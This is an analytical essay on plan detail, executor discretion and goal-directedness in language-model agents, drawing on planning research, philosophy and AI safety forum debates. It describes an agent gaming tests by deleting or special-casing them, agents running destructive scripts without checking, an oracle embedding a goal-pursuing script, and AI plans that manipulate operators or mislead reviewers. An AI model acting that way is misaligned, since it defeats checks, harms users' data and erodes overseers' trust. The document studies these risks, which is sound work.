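Suppose there are five ways to carry out the step "fix the failing tests" that all produce a test run with no failures: correct the bug, change the expected value in the test, delete the test, write a special case for the input that the test uses, or hide the error. Only correcting the bug serves the purpose of the step.

If a step leaves open five equally likely ways to carry it out, and only one is right, the plan is missing log₂(5) = 2.32 bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An executor that chose at random would succeed 1 time in 5. Four such steps leave 9.29 bits open if the choices are independent, and a random executor would have a 1 in 5⁴ = 625 chance of getting all four right.

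Few executors choose at random. One that made the right choice 90% of the time would get four independent steps right 66% of the time. Even at 99% for each step, it would get a hundred steps right only 37% of the time. But the choices may not be independent. An executor that handles failing tests the same way throughout has a 1 in 5 chance of being right all four times, and otherwise is wrong all four times.

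The number of refinements alone is a poor measure of discretion. A programmer could write the correct repair as `last + 1` or `1 + last`, with or without a comment. If there are 100 equally good ways to write it and one way to do each of the other four things, the step has 104 refinements. Specifying one would take 6.70 bits, almost three times as many as before, but an executor choosing at random would succeed 96% of the time.

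A better measure compares the number of refinements with the number that serve the purpose. If *n* refinements are equally likely and *m* of them serve the purpose, the plan is missing log₂(*n*/*m*) bits. That is 2.32 bits if one refinement in five is good, but only 0.06 bits if 100 in 104 are. Adding "without changing the tests" rules out two of the original five refinements and leaves log₂(3) = 1.58 bits missing, so the extra words supply about three quarters of a bit. The every-refinement guarantee means that *m* equals *n* and no information is missing. The some-refinement guarantee means only that *m* is at least 1, so the chance of picking a good refinement could be 1 in 625 or much lower.

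To use the measure, someone has to list the refinements and estimate how likely each one is, which may be feasible for a failing test but not for "secure funding". The measure also doesn't reflect how bad the wrong choices are, since deleting a test and deleting a customer database could each be one option in five.

### Discretion, indifference and ignorance

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew distinctions that help sort out what a step can leave open. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) argued against the view that judges are free to make new law when no rule settles a case. He noted that people use the word "discretion" in several senses, which he illustrated with orders to a sergeant.

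A sergeant told to take the five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in a *weak* sense if it is hard to tell who they are, because applying the order's standard then takes judgment. A sergeant told to pick any five men has discretion in the *strong* sense, because the order sets no standard for choosing them. The second sergeant could still be criticized for a careless or spiteful choice, but not for disobedience.

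Plan A leaves discretion in the weak sense, because the planner has a standard but didn't write it down. Like the order to pick any five men, A doesn't say which option to choose. But a person who gives A to a programmer normally wants a program that works, and would call deleting the test a mistake. Dworkin argued that judges are in much the same position, because legal principles still bind them where the written rules give no answer. Defenders of H. L. A. Hart, his main target, reject that argument. The question is often easier to settle for plans, because the executor can ask the planner what it wanted.

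Dworkin noted another weak sense of discretion, in which nobody can overrule an official's decision. A baseball umpire may have the final say on whether a runner was out, even though there is a correct answer. An executor is in a similar position whenever it takes an action nobody can reverse. A programmer can restore a deleted test from an earlier copy of the code, but may be unable to recall a payment.

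None of these senses covers a case in which the planner lacks a fact. Srivastava and colleagues show how easily a formal model can make missing facts look like choices. In their example, a robot places a block at a location, approaching from the left or the right. If the planner's model omits the direction, the gripper could end up on either side, and the executor decides which. If the model instead omits whether the robot is holding the block, "place the block" could either move it or have no effect. The executor can't choose between these outcomes, because the result depends on whether the robot picked up the block earlier.

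A planner is too cautious if it treats the direction of approach as set by the environment when the robot can choose it. It would find no plan that guarantees a gripper on the left, although the robot only has to approach from that side. If the planner instead treats a missing fact as a choice, its plan relies on the executor to bring about something the executor cannot control. Some effects are too complicated to work out in advance, such as whether one dish will block access to another. Srivastava and colleagues mark these effects as undetermined and leave them to a separate geometric calculation.

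The table applies these distinctions to the conference program.

| What the step leaves open | Example | Does the executor's choice matter? | What the planner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant variation | Writing `last + 1` or `1 + last` | No | Leave it open |
| Choice under a standard (weak discretion) | Repairing the function or deleting the test | Yes, and the planner has a view | State the standard, or name the action |
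| Choice without a standard (strong discretion) | "Give the last day any title you like" | Perhaps, but the planner accepts any answer | Leave it open, or set a standard |
| Missing fact | Whether a colleague has moved the faulty line | The executor can only find out | Look first, or write a branch for each case |

In some rows, more detail does not help. Specifying the order of the terms in `last + 1`, for example, makes the plan longer but no safer.

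### Executors that know more than the planner

Sometimes the executor has the fact that the planner lacks. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues demonstrate this with a travel-booking system in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling. A conventional planning program produces the plan from a formal description of the trip, then passes each booking step to an agent built on the language model Gemma4-31B. The agent looks up real options and their prices. It also receives the traveller's budget, which the formal description leaves out.

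There are good reasons to leave some details out of a plan. Listing every airline, departure time and stopover would make the planning problem very large, and the agent can't find out what the options are until it queries a booking service. But an agent cannot always settle one step without considering the next. For example, the angle at which a robot grasps an object may determine what it can do with the object afterwards. Daneshi and colleagues therefore give each agent information about how its booking fits into the rest of the plan. They report that language models can make such choices for simple tasks, but they give no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the models do this.

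Daneshi and colleagues identify two reasons why the agents are unpredictable. The agents make mistakes, and they are free to choose among refinements, a freedom the paper describes as angelic. Standard methods for planning under uncertainty treat every unpredictable result as outside the agent's control, so they do not directly capture this freedom.

The system has trouble distinguishing mistakes from deliberate choices. If an agent books a different item from the one in the plan, the monitoring program records a "contradiction" error. But under its instructions, the agent must find an alternative when the planned item would exceed the budget. It can therefore trigger an error by following its instructions correctly, because the planner's description contains nothing that would explain the switch.

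After a contradiction, the system keeps the agent's booking, another language-model agent adds it to the formal description, and the system plans the rest of the trip around it. If two bookings clash in time, the system cancels the later one and makes a new plan. It cannot yet handle a trip in which nothing on offer fits the budget, which is a failure of downward refinement. Daneshi and colleagues suggest undoing earlier bookings to free up money, though that would only work for bookings the traveller can cancel.

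They also suggest that agents could propose additions to the planner's description, such as the budget, so that the planner could check whether a switch was necessary. Without the budget, the monitor would record the same contradiction whether an agent switched hotels to save money or because it preferred another one, and the planner would rebuild the trip around either choice.

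## When filling in a step counts as pursuing a goal

When a booking agent replaces a hotel that is over budget, the new booking doesn't show how the agent chose it. There are at least four ways it could have done so:

- *Lookup*: The agent takes the next hotel on a list that someone wrote in advance.
- *Feedback*: The agent lowers the star rating by one, compares the total cost with the budget, and repeats this until the trip is affordable.
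- *Closed search*: The agent compares all the hotels that the traveller's employer has approved and books the cheapest.
- *Open-ended search*: The agent considers what the trip is for and looks for anything that would serve, such as a hotel in the next town, a night train or a video call.

Looking up how to fill in a step requires neither intelligence nor a goal. The executor only has to match the step to an entry, and it will book the next hotel on the list even if the traveller's meeting has moved to another city.

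Feedback requires a target and a way to measure the distance from it, but not intelligence. The agent has only one action available, which it repeats until the cost is low enough. Because it never compares different ways to save money, its behavior is not goal-directed execution.

Closed search is goal-directed in a narrow sense, because the agent compares hotels by price. But someone has already checked that every hotel on the list is acceptable, so a poor choice only wastes some money. The agent may need a lot of computation to find the cheapest option, but it doesn't need to know why the traveller is going.

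Open-ended search requires intelligence and a goal. Nobody has listed the options, so the agent has to think of them, predict what each would lead to, and judge whether the traveller would accept it. A video call would save the most money, but the traveller might lose the contract they were going to sign.

An executor can need intelligence without needing a goal, or the reverse. It needs intelligence when a suitable refinement is hard to find or recognise, and a goal when a refinement's suitability depends on its consequences.

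Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that psychology distinguishes goal-directed behaviour, which involves choosing actions by their outcomes, from habit, which is relatively insensitive to whether its outcome is still worth having. This suggests testing whether an executor has a goal by changing what an action will lead to, keeping the instruction the same, and seeing whether the executor acts differently.

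### Hard cases

The table applies this test to seven executors. Most respond to some changes and ignore others, so it is more useful to ask which aims an executor responds to than whether it has a goal.

| Executor | How it fills in a step | A change it responds to | A change it may ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Lookup, often with some closed search | A different processor | The program is no longer useful |
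| Database query optimiser | Closed search | A table has grown | Nobody needs the answer any more |
| Thermostat | Feedback | The temperature reading falls | The house is empty |
| Robot's motion planner | Closed search | An obstacle on its map moves | The robot is now carrying an open cup |
| Clerk with a rulebook | Lookup, with judgment where a rule is vague | New facts about the case | The decision will harm the applicant |
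| Contractor told to "secure funding" | Open-ended search | A lender withdraws | The terms hurt the client but not the contractor |
| Language-model agent told to "secure funding" | Open-ended search, or recall of what people usually do | A lender withdraws | The usual approach doesn't suit this client |

A simple compiler translates each kind of statement in a program into processor instructions in a fixed way. Most modern compilers also search for faster instructions, but only among those that do the same thing under the rules of the programming language. How safe this search is depends on those rules. For example, C leaves the results of some operations undefined, so a compiler may remove a safety check that the programmer wanted to keep.

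Query optimisers do much more searching. A query describes the information someone wants from a database, such as all customers who ordered in May, but not how to find it. According to *Planner/Optimizer*, a page in the manual of the widely used database system PostgreSQL, a system can execute a query in many ways that produce the same results. PostgreSQL examines all of them if it can and selects the one it estimates will run fastest. A query that combines ten tables one after another can take them in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. When there are too many tables, PostgreSQL picks a reasonable plan without checking every possibility.

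The optimiser therefore aims for speed, but the user doesn't depend on that aim to get the right answer. The every-refinement guarantee holds for the answer even though the executor searches. An exception is a query for any ten rows of a table, because the choice of plan can determine which ten the user receives. If it matters which ten, the query should specify them.

A thermostat keeps a reading close to a set value. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the room goes cold, because the thermostat responds to the reading and has no information about anyone's comfort.

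A motion planner searches for a path that avoids the obstacles on a robot's map. If its constraints include everything that matters, any path it finds is acceptable. But if the robot is carrying an open cup of coffee and the constraints cover only obstacles, the path could still spill the coffee. The search is the same in both cases, so whether it can safely run without further judgment depends on how well someone has described an acceptable path.

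The clerk's work is an example of a task that can require intelligence without a goal. Rejecting an unsigned form only requires checking the form, but deciding whether a flat is someone's "main residence" takes knowledge of how people live. That decision involves discretion in Dworkin's weak sense. The clerk can exercise it without trying to bring about a particular outcome, and is supposed to give the same answer whether it helps or harms the applicant. A clerk who reads the rule generously so that deserving applicants qualify is pursuing a goal.

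The contractor has no rules for choosing how to secure funding. A bank loan, a grant and the sale of half the company would all do it, and the client has not said how much money is enough or what terms would be unacceptable. The contractor has to judge what the client wants and then find a way to get it. A contractor paid a percentage of the money raised also has a reason to raise too much.

A language-model agent given the same words may not carry out the open-ended search that they require. It has learnt from many texts about how businesses raise money, so it could write a pitch to investors simply because that is what usually follows such a request. If the client is a charity that can't sell shares, an agent that searches for ways to achieve the client's aim would look for grants or donations instead.

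### Why acting takes more than execution

Few plans for the physical world can rely on lookup alone. In *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) criticised their field for producing many planners and very few actors, meaning systems that carry out tasks and do all the reasoning this involves. An actor has to refine abstract actions into more detailed ones, monitor whether the world matches its predictions, and revise its earlier refinements when necessary.

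They leave much less to what they call the executor, the devices that exert and control forces on the surroundings. It makes no decisions. This report uses "executor" more broadly, to include what they call the actor as well.

One example is based on the port of Bremen, which has over 120,000 storage places for cars. The overall plan for a car always has the same six steps: unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat and deliver. Anyone could write it by hand. The hard part is turning a step such as "store" into particular operations when cars arrive damaged, storage areas become unavailable and retailers send unexpected orders. Much of this detail can only be filled in during the work, because the necessary information isn't available earlier.

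Another example is a trip from Trento in Italy to Canberra. The traveller books the main flights in advance, but leaves open where to have lunch at Milan airport, and may skip it if time is short. If a delay in Hong Kong means missing the last connection to Canberra, the traveller has to revise the plan. Ghallab and colleagues expect an actor's plans to stay incomplete as long as avoiding possible mistakes isn't worth the modelling, information gathering and planning required. This assumes that the actor can fill the gaps sensibly. An executor that can't will make more mistakes, so it needs a more complete plan for the same trip.

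Ghallab and colleagues accept that some machines, such as automated vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, need no deliberation. These machines do a single job or work in a fixed environment, and their engineers kept the difficult problems out of that environment. A robot that performs many tasks in open surroundings does need to deliberate. Even a repeated instruction can call for different refinements, since a robot may have to move differently after picking something up. The boundary between acting and mere execution is blurred, and it can shift as a system learns.

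Some deliberation of this kind is a closed search. Finding a place for a car in Bremen is one example, if the port's rules exclude every unsuitable place. Deciding what to do with a damaged car that is due on a truck in an hour could require a broader view, since someone has to weigh a late delivery against a hurried repair. The case for actors therefore shows that executors in changing surroundings must make choices, but many of those choices don't require them to pursue the planner's wider purpose.

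### Breaking an intelligent task into simple ones

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a reason to think that even open-ended search can be reduced to steps that need no intelligence. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) quotes a passage from his 1978 book *Brainstorms* and still considers it basically right. In the passage, a programmer who wants to build a computer that can understand questions in English divides the job among imaginary workers, or *homunculi*, such as evaluators, rememberers and overseers. These jobs still require intelligence, so the programmer divides each among smaller, less clever homunculi, until the workers only have to add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, and a machine can replace them.

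If this works for understanding English, a planner could perhaps divide up "secure funding" in the same way. But Dennett's programmer divides up a whole system that can handle many different questions, whereas a plan in the usual sense lists the actions for one job. To match what the system does, the plan would have to include instructions for remembering, comparing and choosing, which would make it a program for working out what to do.

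A clerk could carry out a chess program by hand, one calculation at a time. The clerk wouldn't need to know the rules of chess, and would do the same sums if winning no longer mattered. But the instructions would lead the clerk to compare thousands of possible continuations, and the resulting moves would respond to the opponent's threats. The clerk and the instructions together would choose each move by its likely results, even though the clerk wouldn't be pursuing a goal in the game.

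Dennett's proposal therefore supports the claim that no single part of an intelligent process has to be intelligent. It gives no reason to think that the process as a whole can do without intelligence, because the intelligence comes from how the parts are arranged. A plan could be detailed enough for a clerk to follow and still contain an open-ended search. Someone who read such a plan before approving it could not tell which actions it would lead to.

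Plan D for the conference program contains no such search, because someone found the fault and chose the repair before writing the plan. In *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, Dennett (1989) says that designing a system from the top down in this way takes "genuine foresight" about the problems the system will meet, and a great deal of intelligence in designing even the lowest levels.

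Dennett also quotes the computer scientist Christopher Langton on a related limit. A system of rules can't have a separate rule for every possible situation. It must group situations together and assume that the finer differences don't matter, or test for some special cases and assume there are no others. D relies on an assumption of this kind when it gives a line number without allowing for a colleague's edit.

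Breaking a job down by purpose may also fail to reach the parts that do the work. Dennett came to reject the picture of neurons as obedient workers with assigned jobs, and to think instead that they compete for energy, raw materials and influence. He still held that the simplest parts inside neurons are mechanical. But Gessell and De Brigard (2018) argue in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* that breaking the mind down by purpose may not give results that match an account starting from neurons.

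Language models raise a similar problem for plans. When a model decides to repair a function and leave the test alone, a chip is carrying out a sequence of mechanical steps, adding and multiplying numbers. People can't yet translate most of those steps into instructions about functions and tests, so a planner couldn't necessarily have written the decision out as a plan for someone else.

#### A million small steps

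Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied a very fine division of labour to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models that had to produce the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks, their success rate fell to zero.

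Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a language model, with only the information needed for that move. Each call resembles one of the strangers who continue Turing's calculation from a note. The system generated answers for each move until one was *k* votes ahead of every other, and it discarded answers with warning signs such as bad formatting. It completed all the moves without an error, using relatively small models that were not built for extended reasoning.

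If an answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of *k* with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). With *p* = 0.99, the chance of completing the puzzle without an error is practically zero without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes gives about one wrong move in a million and raises that chance to 34%. A lead of four raises it to 99%.

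The models did not have to work out how to divide up the task, because Meyerson and colleagues assumed that someone had already defined the steps. They left open how a system could find a good division for itself. The puzzle also has a well-known solution that needs no planning. The player alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg round in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Someone could follow this rule without knowing that the aim is to rebuild the stack. No comparable rule exists for securing funding, where a step that is right for one company could ruin another.

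### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

An agent can miss a goal because it lacks the necessary ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt and colleagues separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of the model's capabilities − random performance)

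For example, suppose random choices produce towers that average 15 cm, and a model could average 18 cm if it made full use of its abilities. If its towers actually average 17 cm, it scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67. A weak model can still score 1 by doing as well as its abilities allow. To estimate those abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on separate parts of a task, then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in those tests.

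The tasks used three to five simulated blocks:

- *Information gathering*: Measure the blocks, with some error in each measurement, and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- *Cognitive effort*: Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: Choose two such towers and build them, although a fifth of the actions are replaced at random and distracting text sometimes appears.
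- *Combined task*: Do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task than when it was the whole task. A single measurement was typically off by 10%, and averaging nine would have reduced the error to about 3%. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring out its full abilities.

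These models are now old, and the experiments left out reasoning models because those models often invented the results of their own actions. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that learnt in training to keep its answers short might take fewer measurements because it is also pursuing that goal.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on grids with walls. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model may have learnt to associate keys with progress in games. If so, picking up the key was close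 to a habit, since it no longer helped the model reach the goal.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a map of where the model represented the walls, the goal and itself. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed map. Some of these moves probably matched by chance, because there are only four possible moves and more than one can be optimal. Even so, a model can appear to ignore its goal when it is pursuing that goal on a faulty map. The researchers have not yet shown that the model uses the map to choose its moves.

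Other agents seem to have the opposite problem of pursuing a task too readily. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 90 computer tasks with ambiguous instructions, impossible requests or harmful details that an agent would find only along the way. On average, the models showed an intention to go ahead anyway in 80.8% of tasks and completed the unwanted action in 41.3%. In one task, the agent had to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contained two scripts. Agents often guessed from the names without reading the files, and ran the one that deleted everything.

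The tasks were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the 80.8% figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The results are compatible with those of Everitt and colleagues. In both studies, agents went ahead without gathering information that was easy to get. An agent can be determined to complete a task as worded and still put little effort into finding out which action would serve the task's purpose.

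Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because the same behaviour can fit goals that are more or less specific. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and a tennis player might want to win or to win within a certain time. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score only measures how well a formal model fits the system, and that defining goals precisely enough to avoid the problem is impractical outside toy examples.

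The same difficulty arises with "fix the failing tests". An agent that repairs the function could be aiming for a working program or only for a test run with no failures, since the repair achieves both. An experimenter can separate these two goals by creating a case where they require different actions, as Zhong and colleagues did with tests that contradicted the specification. But the experimenter has to think of both goals first, and the result doesn't rule out other goals that would have led to the same action.

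## Whether detail removes the pursuit of goals or moves it to the planner

Making a plan more detailed might move the pursuit of goals from the executor to the planner without reducing it. A step like "secure funding" may be one that only an executor with a goal can fill in. A more detailed plan would fill it in beforehand, but whoever works out the details has to consider what the funding is for to do that well.

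### The relocation argument

One half of this argument is about coarse plans:

1. Reaching a hard goal requires choices that depend on the facts.
2. If the plan doesn't settle a choice, something has to settle it during execution.
3. Some choices come out right reliably only if someone makes them with the goal in view.
4. So an abstract plan needs an executor that pursues goals.

If a plan is detailed enough to settle every choice, the planner has already made the choices that depend on the goal, so the planner has pursued that goal.

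Suppose a furniture maker needs £200,000 to open a second workshop. A bank would lend the money against the first workshop, an investor would provide it in return for 40% of the company, and a timber merchant would lend it if the company agreed to buy all its timber from them. The best offer depends on how steady the company's sales are and whether the owner hopes to leave the company to their children. An agent told to "secure funding" has to weigh all this, but if the plan tells it to sign the bank's contract by Friday, whoever wrote the plan has already done so.

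Step 4 doesn't follow from the first three, so the argument is weaker than the example makes it look. A plan can be abstract and still settle every choice that depends on the goal. For example, it could specify the bank, the amount and the length of the loan, and leave the agent to arrange the meeting. A plan needs a goal-pursuing executor only if it leaves open a choice that can't reliably be made correctly without pursuing the goal.

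### Choices that come out right without the goal

Sometimes the surroundings leave only one option. Agre and Chapman's walkers took the right hill because only one was in view, and if only one bank lends to companies of this size, the agent doesn't have to choose a bank. But the planner can rely on this only after finding out that there is only one such bank and that its terms are acceptable, which means the planner has done the judging.

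Habits and conventions cover many more cases. A bookkeeper who always asks three banks for a quote and takes the cheapest will usually do fine without asking what the money is for. The habit suits most companies, but it would fail one whose sales stop every winter, because that company needs flexible repayments more than a low rate. So whether the third premise holds depends on how much reliability the job requires. If an occasional poor loan is tolerable, the habit may be enough.

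The executor could also ask the owner to choose. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* counts most agents that search for the best action by some measure as goal-directed, but makes an exception for an agent whose behaviour looks goal-directed only because it is looking at another agent. An assistant who brings every offer to the owner and signs the one the owner picks is like this. The owner chooses with the goal in view, as the third premise requires, so the assistant doesn't need to consider it. This works only while the owner is available, and the owner can pick only from the offers the assistant has found. If nobody has listed the possible sources of money, finding them is itself an open-ended search.

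An aim narrower than the overall goal may be enough. An agent could look for the lowest rate on a five-year loan of £200,000 without caring about the workshop. *Chess bots do not have goals* describes how narrow such an aim can be. According to the paper, a chess program optimises winning, or something close to it, among the legal moves, but doesn't bait weaker opponents into mistakes or seek out more games to win. The paper adds that a larger network or longer training wouldn't change this, because nothing in the program's training rewarded such behaviour.

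The planner still has to choose narrow aims that together achieve the overall goal. An agent told only to find the loan with the lowest rate would take it even if the bank could demand repayment at a month's notice. The planner has to foresee this and add a condition that rules out such loans. Narrow aims therefore shift some of the judgment from the executor to the planner.

Finally, a planner could divide the job among many executors so that each has only a fragment of the goal. One collects quotes, another compares the terms, and another fills in the forms. But *Alignment report reviewer questions* suggests that a fully automated corporation could count as planning even if none of its AI systems had much ability to plan. Groups of AI agents are already common in mathematics. Scientific American reports that the prompt behind one of OpenAI's proofs included an instruction to delegate tasks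 to as many as 64 agents working in parallel.

Such a group has a goal, by the test in the previous section, if its actions would change when their consequences did, whether or not its members have goals. Dividing the work can still make it safer, since a member that sees only loan quotes can't do much with them by itself. But that member also can't notice that the company is borrowing for something foolish.

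A coarse plan can therefore succeed even if its executor doesn't pursue the plan's overall goal. But the plan is likely to fail if such an executor faces important choices in situations too unusual for habit and has nobody to ask. This is common in the long, difficult projects where people would most want a capable planner's help.

### When the planner settles everything

In the LessWrong post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), Raemon reconstructed a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. They were trying to explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about advanced AI, thinks it is so hard to get powerful AI that doesn't pursue goals.

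Wentworth starts with a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Nobody has chosen a plan or acted on one yet. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and using something that pursues goals, because pursuing goals is a fairly simple and effective way to get hard things done. Most ways of acquiring resources also conflict with what people value, because a plan that respects complicated human values has to meet many more conditions.

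An *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, has to find its answer among these same plans. Wentworth concludes that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, though people look for it in the AI that decides and acts. Raemon suggests that a careful researcher could read each plan and reject the harmful ones, but adds that the researcher may not be able to tell which plans are harmful, and may have to read an enormous number before reaching a good one.

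Readers of the dialogue disagreed about how serious this is. Picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits if one plan in a hundred is good, and about 33 bits if one in ten billion is. One reader thought the second case was not fundamentally harder, because engineers can train a model to imitate people's judgments of plans and then use it to guide the search. Another objected that people couldn't supply enough judgments if each took ten hours of thought. At that rate, reading ten billion plans would take over 11 million years. The first reader answered that people can also say which of two bad plans is better, or which part of a plan is wrong, so the model can learn before anyone has seen a good one.

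Reviewers' mistakes may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose one plan in ten billion is good, the rest are harmful, and a reviewer accepts every good plan and one in a million harmful ones. The reviewer would accept about 10,000 harmful plans for every good one. A second reviewer of the same quality would cut that to one harmful plan for every hundred good ones if the two made mistakes independently, but a plan that misleads one reviewer may well mislead the other.

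These figures assume that the planner picks at random from all possible plans, which no real planner does. A language model asked how to raise £200,000 suggests things that people usually suggest, and most of them are harmless. Another reader pointed out that "most plans" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to weight the plans. If short plans get more weight, "build something that pursues the goal and let it do the work" gets a high weight because it is short. For every plan of this kind, there should be a longer one that lists what the goal-pursuing system would have done. The reader suggested that hard problems may be exactly those for which the longer plan is much longer.

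Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares explained under Raemon's dialogue why the difference can be so large. A biologist chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the last. A complete plan would need a branch for every possible result, and some results would make the biologist rethink the theory behind the whole project. The planner would have to do that rethinking in advance for every branch, including those that never happen. A plan that says "Do some science and digest the results" is far shorter, but whoever carries it out must be able to do science.

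Soares therefore expects one of four outcomes when an oracle faces a hard enough problem. It may find no plan, or it may run out of time and memory. It may give a plan that includes a reasoning system to make decisions along the way, in which case people have to worry about that system's aims. Or it may ask for new observations as they come in and give one action at a time, in which case it might as well be acting itself. Soares allows that some problems that sound hard may be exceptions, and that a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

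*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a thought experiment in which an oracle includes a reasoning system in its plan without intending to. The oracle only predicts text, and has no goals and no memory of its earlier answers. Its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it gives a script of a few lines. The script prompts the same AI for a list of ideas and for a program to carry out each one, then runs the programs.

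Like the chess program a clerk could carry out by hand, the script needs no judgment to follow but contains a search, so a reader can't tell which programs it will run. The user in the story sees this and doesn't run it. The essay acknowledges that declining would be much harder if an intelligent agent had been trying to get the user to run the script, so an oracle without goals is safer in that respect.

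### Chess, mathematics and companies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered Raemon's dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with tasks ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. In between were writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company. Wentworth's argument clearly fails for chess, because programs that search through moves already beat grandmasters and are not dangerous. Ngo thought it very probably failed for the poem too, guessed it failed for the Riemann hypothesis, and was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy.

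The argument is worded the same way for every task, so it can't show whether curing cancer requires independence and persistence. People need a lot of both to do medical research, but that may be because they are badly suited to abstract thinking. They are also badly suited to chess, and a program with neither quality can beat them at it.

Several readers replied that chess is safe because programmers can describe every position and every legal move. A planner that knew about the rest of the world might look beyond the board for the surest way to win. One reader imagined it advising the player to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would realise the player knew about an affair, and would lose on purpose.

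Ngo agreed that a system that pursues goals more broadly would do better at such tasks, but not that such a system is needed to do them very well. Ngo cared about how broadly the *first* system able to do a useful task would pursue goals, since people could use that system before anyone built a more dangerous one.

Another reader thought the risk depends heavily on what form the planner's answers can take. If it can only propose a chemical mixture to inject into patients, a mixture of tiny robots that seized power and then organised cancer research would count as an answer, but it would be so intricate that a search would probably find ordinary drugs first. Some of those drugs would kill the patient along with the cancer, which is bad but limited harm. If the planner instead proposes a computer program to run on a server, the program has to gain some influence over the world before it can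 treat anyone, and gaining more would be a small further step.

The relocation argument is consistent with this. It implies that someone or something must search for a good answer, but searching among mixtures is less dangerous than searching among everything a program could do. A narrow aim is therefore less risky than a broad one, even if the search behind it is just as powerful. The same reader still expected strong economic pressure to build systems with broader aims, because they can do more.

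In September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 autonomous agents under their direction had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). A month earlier, Anthropic had told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis (Channel Insider, *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, 2026). The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but according to Anthropic it raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%.

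Ngo was right that AI could solve such problems before it could take over the galaxy. But thousands of autonomous agents are very different from a chess program that considers only legal moves, so chess was a poor guide to what kind of system would solve them first. Delegating mathematics is probably safe mainly because a wrong proof does little harm and other people can check it. Sometimes a computer can check it too, as with Claude's result on the bound.

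The instruction "Take a real stab" also contains almost no detail, and Claude came back with a different theorem from the one it was aiming for. Mathematicians were glad to have it, but if the furniture maker's agent came back with £60,000 and a plan for a smaller workshop, it would have made a decision that belonged to the owner.

### Whether people become part of the machinery

Drexler's proposal separates planning from acting, and the simplest way to do that is to have people carry out the AI's plans. Participants in another forum discussion disagreed about whether this separates the two. One argued that the people become part of the machinery that executes the plan. If an AI is good enough at predicting people, giving a plan to a person isn't much different from giving it to a robot.

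Another participant described how the separation could work. Someone asks for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, and the plan's first step is to persuade the operator, with a particular argument, that paperclips are the best thing in the world. The operator stops reading and doesn't carry out the plan.

The first participant doubted that a competent AI would ever produce such a plan. If the argument persuades the operator, the operator won't stop reading. If it doesn't, a competent AI would have predicted the failure and left the argument out.

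The reply was that the AI might search for plans that would produce many paperclips *if someone carried them out*, without considering the reader at all. It would have a reason to influence the reader only if it searched for plans that would produce many paperclips *if someone read them*. Drexler relies on the same distinction when he proposes optimising advice for the results it would have if the client followed it.

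The first participant accepted the difference but expected it to fade. People would correct the AI until it stopped producing plans they could see were manipulative, and by then it might produce whatever plans got past them. A third participant similarly argued that if developers train the AI by rewarding plans only for seeming effective, they will get effective plans that nobody wants to use, but if they reward plans for looking acceptable, they encourage the AI to mislead whoever is judging.

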